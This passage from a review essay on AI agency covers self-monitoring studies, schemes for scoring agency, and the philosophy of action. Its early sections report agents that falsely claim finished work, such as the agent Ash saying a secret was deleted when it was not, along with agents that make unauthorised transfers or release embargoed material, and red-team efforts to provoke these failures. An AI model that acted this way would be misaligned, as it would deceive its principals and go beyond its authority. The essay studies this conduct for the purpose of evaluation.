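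Separate checkers can do much worse. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) had five models judge whether customer-service agents had done what they claimed. Each judge's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with a full specification of the task, while a simple statistical program based on word patterns reached 0.83. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success, but removing the agent's words didn't raise any score above 0.65. It may be easier to judge a result by looking at it, as the robot judge did, than by reconstructing it from a record.

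### When a checker is part of the agent

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) includes the harness in the agent. Under that definition, a second model that the harness runs is also part of the agent, so its corrections count as self-control.

Where a checker's code runs does not fully settle whether it is part of the assistant. It seems reasonable to count a checker as part of the assistant if its findings feed back into the run and it works to the same mandate. If a vendor built a checker into the harness that only sent its own staff a weekly report, it would fail the first condition because it would never change what the assistant does. A bank's fraud check can change what the assistant does, but it fails the second condition because it works for the bank. Similarly, a shopper who consults a written list is checking their own shopping,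 even though the list is on paper, while the shop's security guard is not part of the shopper.

This means an assistant can lose self-control when somebody edits its harness, so an evaluator should test it with the checker on and off. The principal may care less about the boundary than about whether the checker and the model it checks make different mistakes.

### Claims of finished work

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and their own virtual computers, and over two weeks had twenty AI researchers try to make them misbehave. In one case, which Cheong and colleagues also cite, a researcher who was not the owner emailed an agent named Ash a fictional password and then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It eventually reset its whole local email setup and claimed that the secret was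 gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

Shapira and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities and didn't estimate how often they occur. Advani estimated how often agents that fail a task claim success, using 9,876 recorded customer-service runs by eight families of models. The rate was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem had gone away. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the check may not explain the whole gap, but an assistant working overnight has no customer to check its work.

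More recent models also overstate what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files small enough to fit into their input. Reading a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as covered, but agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs they claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

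It is hard to say whether this is a failure of monitoring. Each agent had the record of opened files in its context but may never have compared it with the list of files to review. Just before the final report, an evaluator could ask the agent which files it hadn't opened. If the agent answered correctly and then claimed a complete review, it would have monitored its work well enough but failed to act on the result. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) gives some evidence that agents leave facts they have recorded out of their reports. An observer answering questions about 37 programming tasks could recover 40.7 percentage points more from the agent's full record than from its messages to the user alone.

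In other cases the agent checks the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". As a result, the contribution it was supposed to update hadn't changed.

Training that rewards only outcomes may encourage false reports, because it gives a model no reason to report failures along the way. *EnvOpt* (2026) compares two practice runs in which a tool rejected an attempt to deliver some audio clips. One agent admitted the failure, and the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later completed the delivery, and both received full reward because the automatic check covered only the final state.

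### Knowing one's limits and acting on them

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) directly tests the step from monitoring to control. The benchmark covers sixteen models and four levels of self-knowledge. The first three levels concern monitoring. A model has to judge its accuracy within a subject, carry that judgement over to tasks that need the same skill, and predict how it will do on tasks that combine subjects. The fourth level concerns control and requires the model to act on this self-knowledge.

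Self-monitoring was already poor on combined tasks. In the larger of two rounds of tests, every model's confidence averaged above 73%, but each got fewer than 54% right. Models could partly predict which subjects they were better at, and the final experiment tested whether they acted on those predictions. Wang counted a "confident failure" when a model answered wrongly in one of its weak subjects without using a tool or asking for help.

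| Condition | Mean confident failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| The model has no information about its scores | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores in each subject | 0.605 |
| The model also gets an instruction about what to do with them | 0.514 |
| An outside program uses the scores to decide for it | 0.143 |

Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control rather than monitoring. The second row is the best evidence for this, because the models had the information and did no better. But a score for a whole subject is a weak guide to whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Part of the drop in the last row is also automatic, because a model can't confidently fail a task that the program takes away. The model would not have failed 38.7% of the tasks the program took away.

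The third row matters more for assistants. Some of the failures seem to have happened because nobody told the models what to do with their scores. An assistant's mandate can specify how unsure it should be before it asks. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

### Declining to act

Self-control can mean holding back when acting would be a mistake. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent should act. The other version differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or two records that contradict each other, and the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

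The best of seventeen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. But Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of those that called for restraint, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. A principal who mostly wants routine bookings done might prefer Gemini, while one who has given the assistant access to a savings account would surely prefer Opus.

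In one kind of failure, an agent that had to cancel a flight and book another noticed a problem with the new booking only after cancelling the original flight, when it was too late to help. Models were also no better at holding back on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only asked for information.

Agents could discover some of the problems only during the task. In 74% of the cases where they failed to stop for one of these problems, a tool's output had already included the warning sign. This suggests a failure of control but doesn't establish one, because a model can receive text without recognising what it means. Individual runs give clearer evidence, because the agents stated the warning sign and still didn't act on it. GPT-5.4 read out a label saying that some material was confidential and embargoed, then produced the material. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a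 required verification tool was missing and made unauthorised $500 transfers anyway.

### Reports of internal states

An assistant's log can show which hotel it booked, but not necessarily why. If models could report their internal states accurately, a principal could ask the assistant for its reasons. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for this kind of introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred that state by reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, so a model with an urge to say "love" doesn't qualify merely by saying "I'm thinking about love".

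Lindsey recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown the fourth condition directly, and leaves aside whether the models have experiences.

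Later work suggests that models often detect a disturbance without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the most favourable point in the network, one of them, Qwen3, reported an injection 53.9% of the time, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of cases at any point. Almost 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple". Neither model reported an injection when there was none. At one setting, however, injections also led Qwen3 to say, 29% of the time, that it felt as though it had hands.

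Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such models may only be detecting that something is odd. They added trials in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone directly altering its internal activity. Four open models frequently mistook these for injections. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that even the tests models pass can be easy. They disturbed a model's processing of one of nine sentences, and the model identified the sentence 89.6% of the time. But a simple classifier could read the location from the model's activity 99.1% of the time, and did better than chance even on an untrained network. A model that can report such an easily detected change may still have no access to its reasons for choosing a hotel.

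Part of the evidence that models can introspect comes from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. Singh and colleagues agree that introspection requires privileged access but don't consider it sufficient, because a model might predict its answer just by starting to work it out.

A state can also affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain state" that changed what a model did. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training it hardly ever reported the state more often than in matched controls. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) may help explain why. It found that one small group of components influences whether a model reports a change at all, and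 another helps select the location it reports. Suppressing the first group can prevent the report even when the second still supplies the location.

These experiments all concern monitoring, but Lindsey also tested control by asking models to think about a word, or not to think about it, while writing an unrelated sentence. The models' internal representation of the word was stronger when they were told to think about it. The models therefore had some control over an internal state, but they exercised it on someone else's instruction and not for a purpose of their own.

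### Frankfurt's addicts

None of these tests measure the kind of self-reflection that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in a 1971 article on free will, in which people have desires about their desires. Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts who both want the drug. One also wants to be free of that desire and to act on the desire to abstain instead. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire they act on. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to determine what one does, and held that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

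A wanton can still reason well about how to get what they want. A wanton addict might keep notes on which dealers are reliable, notice a mistake and correct it. That would be monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense, even if the addict had no view about whether to want the drug. Likewise, an assistant that notices it has booked the wrong Thursday is comparing the booking with its aim. To endorse or reject that aim, it would have to assess the aim itself. Adding a second checker to monitor the first wouldn't make it do so, because the second would measure the work against the same aim.

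An assistant might review six months of its bookings and find that it nearly always takes the first acceptable hotel on the list. To reject this tendency in Frankfurt's sense, it would have to recognise the tendency as its own, judge it by some standard, and want a different tendency to guide it. This would also have to have some effect on what it does later. The assistant's statement that it has rejected the tendency is weak evidence because, as Lindsey notes, models learn from text in which people describe their inner lives. The day after the agent Ash wrecked its own email under pressure, it posted online that it "can and will refuse harmful requests even from authority figures".

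An evaluator could test whether an assistant's endorsements track its aims by telling it that it has a tendency it doesn't have. If it endorses whatever it is told about itself, they don't. It is harder to tell whether the assistant is judging its tendencies by its own standard or by the mandate's. If the mandate is to book the best-value hotel, an assistant that stops taking the first one it finds is only correcting an error. Evidence of endorsement would have to come from cases that the mandate leaves open, where the assistant keeps favouring one aim over another however the question is worded, and tries to make later runs do the same.

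Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, and asked why they should count as the person's own any more than first-order ones do. Frankfurt later appealed to wholeheartedness, meaning commitment without unresolved conflict. An assistant's higher-level preferences would presumably come from the same training as its lower-level ones, which raises the separate question of whether any of its aims are its own.

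### Whether a principal would want it

A principal who wants to save money on hotels would probably like to hear an assistant say, "I keep taking the first hotel on the list. Should I compare more of them?" The principal would be less pleased if the assistant decided that thrift was an unworthy aim and began booking better hotels, even if its reflection was sincere and perhaps wise.

Obedience alone may not be enough in an assistant. An accountant who refuses to be the sort of person who falsifies accounts protects the public, and often the client too, in situations that no written rule foresaw. But an assistant able to reject a bad aim could also reject a spending limit, and the principal can't know in advance which aims and limits it will still accept after reflecting on them.

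One compromise is to let the assistant monitor its own aims, report any conflict and decline a task if necessary, but let only the principal replace one aim with another. This gives the principal control but makes them dependent on the assistant's reports, and an agent that doesn't disclose that it left files unopened may not disclose its motives either.

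## Combining the features into a definition or score

An assistant may plan a trip to Lisbon well but fail to notice that the airline never issued the ticket. Whether the assistant counts as an agent, and to what degree, depends on how a definition combines planning, self-monitoring and the other features.

A well-known list of such features comes from psychology. In 2001, Albert Bandura described four core features of human agency:

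- Intentionality: people form intentions, which include plans for carrying them out.
- Forethought: they set goals and anticipate the likely results of their actions.
- Self-reactiveness: they motivate themselves and regulate what they do as they carry out a plan.
- Self-reflectiveness: they examine their own thoughts, abilities and aims, and correct them.

Bandura's features of agency are close to planning, anticipation and self-monitoring. But forethought concerns the results of one's own actions, whereas an assistant also has to anticipate somebody else's needs. Self-reflectiveness includes asking whether an aim is worth pursuing, which goes well beyond checking a booking. Bandura also wrote about "proxy agency", getting what one wants through other people, which describes the principal's position rather than the assistant's.

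Suppose an evaluator rates an assistant 1 for each of the first three features and 0 for self-reflectiveness. If the definition requires all four features, the assistant is not an agent. If the evaluator averages the ratings, the assistant scores 0.75. A profile of (1, 1, 1, 0) shows readers which feature is missing but doesn't settle whether the assistant is an agent.

### Four lists for AI systems

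Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat each agent as a point in a space with seven capacities as its dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy.

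Lassiter and Bent use environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency in memory, context and intent). Upreti and colleagues propose scores from 0 to 1 for context sensitivity, temporal continuity, coordination across tools and types of input, adaptive interaction, and metacognitive monitoring.

| Feature | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chai and Railton | Lassiter and Bent | Upreti and colleagues |
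| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pursuing goals | Yes, by complexity | Yes | Yes | Not separately |
| Planning | Within goal complexity | Yes | Not separately | Within adaptive interaction |
| Changing the environment | Yes | Not separately | Yes | Through tools |
| Learning | No | Yes | Yes | Within a session only |
| Memory and consistency | No | Only for more advanced agents | Yes | Yes |
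| Self-monitoring | No | Yes, with planning | No | Yes |
| Range of tasks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Acting for a principal | Only as a source of control | No | No | No |

No list has a dimension for acting on someone's behalf. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, which includes the words "on your behalf", but none of their dimensions measures this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale includes the principal, but only as someone whose control shrinks as the rating rises. At level 0 a system can act only as its principal dictates, at level 3 it needs the principal's input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight.

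This omission could produce odd ratings. An evaluator who judged autonomy by behaviour would probably rate an assistant that bought a non-refundable ticket against the principal's instructions as more autonomous than one that asked before buying it.

### Ferreira's minimum

Ferreira uses all three methods of combining features: a minimum to determine whether a system is an agent, a profile to record which features it has, and a score to measure how fully they operate. The mandate is not part of the minimum, but it is included in the profile and score of an agent that acts for a principal.

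The minimum consists of five elements: standing intentions, perception, weighing what matters, choice within limits, and revision after feedback. The profile adds four more that every complete agent should have. Three concern deciding whether, when and how to act, including the choice to hold back, and the fourth is a record of behaviour that others can inspect. Agents that act for a principal need five further elements, such as an explicit mandate, and symbiotic agents need another four.

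A rater gives each element one of three scores:

- 1 if the system has a distinct mechanism for it that helps determine what the system does
- ½ if the element is partial or implicit, for example because it doesn't carry over from one task to the next
- 0 if it is absent

A system that scores 0 on any of the five required elements isn't an agent. Ferreira calls it a "delegated system" if it has a mandate and an "unmandated system" if it doesn't. A system that scores at least ½ on all five is an agent, and whether it is autonomous or delegated depends on the mandate. A delegated agent is also symbiotic if it fully meets the conditions of a standing mandate, continuing coupling and personalisation.

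A system's total score doesn't affect whether it passes. A system with five scores of ½ has 2.5 points and passes, while one with four scores of 1 and a single 0 has 4 points and fails. Ferreira's ratings show a similar pattern. Mixed-initiative interaction, the research tradition behind Horvitz's interruption rule, covers 61% of the nine shared elements, more than any other earlier approach compared. But a system built on it alone would fail because it lacks the element of choice within limits, while a chat assistant with memory passes with only 39%.

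### The chatbot with and without memory

A chatbot without memory fails on one element, weighing what matters. It evaluates its replies, since it may refuse a harmful request or ask what an unclear one means, but Ferreira sets two conditions for scoring even ½ on this element. The evaluation must draw on something the system has beyond the current input, such as a memory of earlier conversations or a prediction of what an action would cause. It must also weigh how much the situation matters, not just apply a fixed rule. A filter that forwards messages from important senders during meetings meets the first condition because it uses stored information about the senders and the calendar, but it fails the second because it applies a fixed rule.

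Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email declining a dinner invitation. Without memory, the chatbot writes a polite refusal, but with memory it might recall that the host is a client the user has been trying to win over for months, and ask whether to suggest another date. Memory raises the score for weighing what matters from 0 to ½ and leaves the other scores unchanged. Coverage of the nine shared elements rises from 3/9 (33%) to 3.5/9 (39%), and the chatbot's classification changes from delegated system to delegated agent.

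This difference may not deserve so much importance. Stored memories and earlier messages from the same conversation both reach a language model as text in its input. If the user had mentioned the client at the start of a long conversation, the chatbot without memory could have raised the same concern an hour later. Ferreira doesn't count conversation history, because it is part of the input, and counts stored text only if retrieving it enriches the evaluation. But the two warnings would look identical to the user. To tell the chatbots apart, an evaluator would have to find out where each one got the fact.

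The distinction is useful in practice because only the chatbot with memory can bring up the client next month. But that is a reason to require continuity over time, and a definition could include that requirement directly.

### The aligned score

Ferreira's single score starts with capability, a weighted average of the scores for all the elements that an agent of its kind needs. It then falls with every violation of the agent's limits:

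Aligned score = capability × e^(−β × total severity)

Each violation has a severity from 0 to 1, and β sets how strict the evaluator is. As an invented example, suppose a symbiotic travel assistant fully has nine of its 18 required elements and partly has the other nine. With equal weights, its capability is (9 + 4.5) / 18 = 0.75. It moves a meeting without permission, with a severity of 0.1, and buys a forbidden non-refundable ticket, with a severity of 0.3. If β is 1, the result is

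0.75 × e^(−(0.1 + 0.3)) = 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.50

A stricter evaluator who set β at 3 would get 0.23. If the assistant had crossed a boundary the parties had marked inviolable, its score would be zero. Ferreira lets each evaluator choose β and the severity scale, and says scores are comparable only when evaluators use the same ones.

Even then, an assistant with a capability of 0.50 and no violations would score 0.50, the same as a more capable assistant that breaks rules. Most principals would want to know which of the two they were getting.

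The total severity also grows with time. An assistant that commits one violation of severity 0.1 every month has a total of 1.2 after a year, which lowers its score from 0.75 to 0.23 when β is 1. After two years the score is 0.07, although the assistant commits violations no more often than before. Evaluators would have to compare assistants over equal periods or use a rate of violations.

An assistant can serve its principal badly without lowering its score. The secretary agent that declined all twelve invitations from a neighbouring laboratory may have stayed within its authority, in which case it would keep its full capability score. Ferreira also recommends assessing capability, violations, observability and agency loss separately, and a principal would learn more from those results than from the combined score.

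### A larva, a vacuum cleaner, a script and an assistant

Simple systems are a good test of where a definition sets its minimum. Chai and Railton discuss a sponge larva, which has only a precursor to a nervous system and can't plan, but swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a coral reef to anchor itself. They also discuss a "smart" robot vacuum that learns a map of a room by wandering, checks periodically for dust, and turns itself on or off. We can add a script that backs up a calendar every midnight, and an assistant with the mandate "take care of my travel and calendar".

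Some minimum definitions of agency are shorter than Ferreira's. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) combine two of them into a definition that requires interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity (guidance by goals). The first, from Floridi and Sanders, requires interaction with an environment, autonomy, and adaptability, meaning that the system learns from experience. The second, from Barandiaran and colleagues, requires a system to be distinct from its environment, to start interactions itself, and to have goals or norms that guide its behaviour.

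Ferreira rated scheduled rules like the script. The other entries below show one plausible way to apply the published definitions. The four numbers are, in order, the levels of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

| System | Ferreira's minimum | Wissuchek and Zschech's conditions | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels | Sum of levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponge larva | Probably fails | Fails unless it learns | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 10 |
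| Robot vacuum | Fails | Passes | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 |
| Midnight script | Fails | Fails | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Travel assistant | Passes | Passes if it learns | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 13 |

The vacuum's map meets Ferreira's condition that an evaluation must draw on something beyond the current input. But comparing the dust level with a threshold is a fixed rule, so the vacuum still scores 0 for weighing what matters. A model that weighed the dust against the noise and the time of night might pass.

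The larva is harder to judge. Biologists have suggested that some marine larvae become less choosy about where to settle as their energy runs down. If sponge larvae do this, they arguably weigh a site against their own condition, and might score ½. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either the larva or the vacuum "some title to being an agent", as long as we remember how limited both are.

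The script does poorly on every measure. Upreti and colleagues count a system that takes the same steps on every input as insensitive to context. They say their profile applies to any system whose full trajectory an evaluator can observe, so an evaluator could try it on the vacuum, for example by moving the sofa, which should change the vacuum's route, and then changing the curtains, which shouldn't.

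Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote their levels for AI systems and don't add them up. The table shows that adding them would be a mistake, because the larva and the vacuum both total 10, as does ChatGPT-3.5 in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own ratings. The larva is simple, but its total is that high because nobody supervises it, which gives it the highest possible autonomy level.

The efficacy scale also fits assistants badly. It covers simulated environments, physical environments, and "mediated" ones, where an agent affects the real world only through people. An assistant that pays for a flight with a stored card acts directly on a real system without moving a physical object, so none of the three categories fits. The efficacy levels for the script and the assistant are therefore only the closest available.

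All of these approaches count a capable travel assistant as an agent. Their disagreements about the minimum requirements for agency mostly concern simpler systems, so a principal choosing between two assistants needs to know how capable each one is and how it uses its authority.

### Choosing the weights

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four real systems, which are now fairly old.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
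| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

With equal weights, Waymo scores 14 and Claude scores 13. If generality counts three times, Claude scores 19 and Waymo scores 18. We can't determine the right weighting from the two systems themselves. A road-safety regulator would care most about efficacy, while an economist studying jobs might care most about generality. The levels are also only ranks, so there is no reason to think that going from 2 to 3 on generality should count as much as going from 3 to 4 on autonomy.

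Some systems can be ranked from their profiles without weights. One system ranks above another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, Claude ranks above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. The other three of the six possible pairs cannot be ranked without choosing weights.

Weights could also come from data. In *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks*, Sharma, Rao and colleagues (2023) drew on Bandura's theory and used intentionality, motivation, self-efficacy and self-regulation as features. They collected 83 text conversations in which pairs of interior designers discussed which chair to put in a room. They measured agency by asking each designer afterwards who had influenced each part of the design. A regression showed a significant effect for intentionality, meaning that a designer stated clear preferences.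 Strong self-efficacy and self-regulation were mainly associated with parts that the two designers had influenced together. Equal weights would therefore probably have predicted poorly who had the most influence.

Weights that predict influence over a chair's design don't suit an assistant that acts for someone. Sharma and colleagues rated self-efficacy as strong when a person kept pressing a preference for several turns after the other person had argued against it. An assistant that kept arguing for a flight its user didn't want would score well on self-efficacy but serve the user badly.

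### Disagreement between raters

Sharma and colleagues asked trained annotators to rate each feature as strong, moderate or absent, using written definitions with examples. The annotators agreed 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.42 for self-regulation to 0.53 for intentionality. The exchanges they rated were short and about furniture, and raters would surely find months of an assistant's logs harder.

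Requiring every element makes disagreement between raters a bigger problem. If two raters agree on each of Ferreira's five elements 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Their verdicts may still match, for example if each finds a different element missing, but their reasons would differ.

Ferreira lists the reliability of the scoring as an open problem, and advises raters to flag any required element that is close to the line between absent and partial and, where it helps, to report the alternative verdict too. This is sensible for research but awkward for law. If a regulation used Ferreira's definition of "agent", a chatbot with a memory setting could be covered only while the user had memory turned on.

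In a profile, the same half point changes only one entry. But a legislator still has to set a cut-off later, when deciding which profiles a rule covers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile already includes a minimum, since they say that a system with no goal, or no ability to influence its environment, is not an agent.

### Whether the features vary independently

If two features always rise and fall together, averaging their scores counts the same ability twice, and listing both in a profile adds no information. Some features overlap by definition. Chai and Railton define expectation as a combination of representation and goal-directedness. They define autonomy as the ability to exercise the other six capacities without outside control, so an agent with none of those six can't score well on autonomy.

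Other features may be linked because they depend on the same part of a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to raise both autonomy and goal complexity, so one engineering change could raise an agent's total score through both features. But some features vary separately. In Guo and colleagues' banking tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 had nearly the same planning score but very different scores for recovering from errors.

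Upreti and colleagues' method disturbs the agent in a different way for each of its five criteria, so it could show how separate the criteria are. To test temporal continuity, the evaluator inserts facts that contradict later ones, or extends a session beyond what the model can read at once. To test coordination, the evaluator removes tools and checks whether the agent does better with the full set than with the best single tool. If a longer session lowered the scores for adaptation and self-monitoring as much as the score for continuity, all three scores would probably reflect a shared weakness in memory.

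Adding a dimension for acting on a principal's behalf would create the opposite problem. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, an assistant gains autonomy as its principal gives up oversight. If the new dimension measured how well the principal could direct the assistant, its score would tend to fall as the autonomy score rose. The average of the two might then stay the same even as an obedient assistant became one that nobody could control.

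### Proposals and applications

Few of these schemes have been tested much on real systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel placed four real products on their scales by judging from what was known about each, without running tests. Ferreira scored seven kinds of system, including chatbots, but reports no empirical results. Chai and Railton use examples only to illustrate their dimensions. Lassiter and Bent attach existing metrics and benchmarks to each of their dimensions, so evaluators have tests to run but no agreed way to combine the results. Wissuchek and Zschech applied their typology to example systems, using both human and AI judgement. Sharma and colleagues collected ratings of real conversations, and tested language models only on the task of choosing a chair.

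Upreti and colleagues leave their benchmark to later work, but they state a hypothesis it could test. They argue that agents with the same success rate can have different profiles, and that these differences should predict different failures in use. An evaluator could compare two assistants that each complete 80% of test trips, one scoring low on continuity and the other on self-monitoring. The first should tend to forget the principal's spending limit, and the second to report bookings it never made. If both failed in the same ways, the principal could rely on the success rate alone.

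## Whether an assistant's goals and reasons are its own

According to some philosophers, a travel assistant could do well on every test of planning, initiative and self-monitoring and still not be an agent. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about agency in philosophy and AI, Facal (2026) describes a tension between how the two fields use the word. AI researchers often call a system an agent without supposing that it has a subjective point of view or much moral responsibility. Philosophers usually expect more, and may ask whether an assistant that books a flight to Lisbon has any goals or reasons of its own, or only its principal's.

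### The standard theory of action

Philosophical discussion of agency rests largely on work by Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963. On the standard view, an agent is something that can act intentionally, and what it does is an action if it is intentional under some description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, which turns on the light and also, unknown to him, warns a prowler that he is home. These are all descriptions of one action. He did not intend to warn anybody, but warning the prowler is still something he did, because he intended to turn on the light. If he had stumbled against the switch in the dark, it would not have been an action, because it would not have been intentional under any description.

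Davidson also held that a person's reasons cause their actions. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the example of someone who takes coffee from a cupboard because they want coffee and believe there is some in there. But the desire and the belief have to cause the action in the right way. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The climber's desire and belief cause the fall, but he doesn't drop the man on purpose.

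Something similar could happen to an assistant deciding whether to cancel a hotel room. If it takes so long that the payment page times out and the website releases the room, its deliberation has caused the cancellation, but the assistant didn't cancel the room.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can build on the standard theory to argue that AI assistants are not agents:

1. An agent has to be able to act on intentions.
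2. Intentions require mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and goals of one's own.
3. An assistant has only the goals that its principal gives it or that its developer trained into it.
4. An assistant is therefore not an agent.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. According to the paper, AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically, and any randomness in their answers is their developers' decision. The paper also raises the practical concern that talk of artificial agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them.

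The point about determinism adds little and is less serious than the point about where the goals come from. Nobody has established whether earlier events determine everything people do, and many philosophers think people would still be agents if so. The paper is surely right that random numbers don't make a choice more one's own, but this applies to people as much as to software.

### Action without intention

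Some philosophers deny that agency requires intentions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a "non-intentional" view, on which someone exercises agency when they spontaneously get up to dance as music starts or catch a falling object by reflex.

But the dancer and the catcher routinely form intentions, so one unplanned action by either doesn't show that something incapable of intentions could be an agent. An assistant's work is also unlike a reflex. Arranging a conference trip over three months means settling on a flight and fitting other things around it, which is the role Bratman gave to intentions. The sceptic therefore seems entitled to this premise, at least for assistants.

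### Beliefs and desires as roles

Whether an assistant can have intentions depends partly on what beliefs and desires are. Functionalists define a mental state by its role in a system, much as we define a mousetrap as anything that catches mice. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several versions of this idea to "language agents", language models with added memory and planning. Hilary Putnam's version defines a belief by its relations to other states, and perhaps to inputs and outputs, like the states of an abstract computer. David Lewis's version starts with truisms, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, and defines mental states as whatever states make those truisms true. Software could satisfy either definition. A stricter version, psychofunctionalism, takes the roles from scientific psychology, and its supporters might deny that language agents have beliefs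 because the agents' internal workings differ so much from ours.

Suppose an assistant's notes contain the sentence "The hotel can be cancelled free of charge until Friday". On Lewis's approach, the note works as a belief if the assistant wrote it because of evidence, would correct it after reading new terms, and relies on it when deciding what to do on Thursday. *AI Wellbeing* even suggests that such agents have a language of thought, which is English. However, a note the assistant never acts on would not be a belief, and the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their own written plans.

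*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) therefore treats the existence of such states as "largely an empirical matter", and cites research on how language models represent places and dates as an example of the evidence. The paper also considers the objection that AI systems are really just mechanisms, even if it is useful to talk as if they had intentions. This objection fails because a neurologist could describe a person's brain as a mechanism too, and nobody concludes from this that the person has no beliefs.

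A less demanding view, interpretationism, builds on the intentional stance. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024), so even very simple creatures may qualify.

On the other side, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, an assistant's email booking a hotel room has no literal meaning, even though the hotel will still hold the room. The clerk would be reading a meaning into it, as a walker might read "help" in a pattern of driftwood. The comparison is strained because an assistant, unlike driftwood, can answer the clerk's questions. But answering sensibly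 is behaviour, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is about the intentions behind it.

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asks a question that fits the standard theory well: if language models act intentionally, which intentional actions do they perform? When an assistant writes "Your flight is booked", it may be telling its principal about the flight, or it may only be producing a suitable reply. The second seems more likely if the assistant hasn't checked the booking. Its output could then be intentional under the description "producing a suitable reply" but not under "telling the principal about the flight", which is the description the principal cares about.

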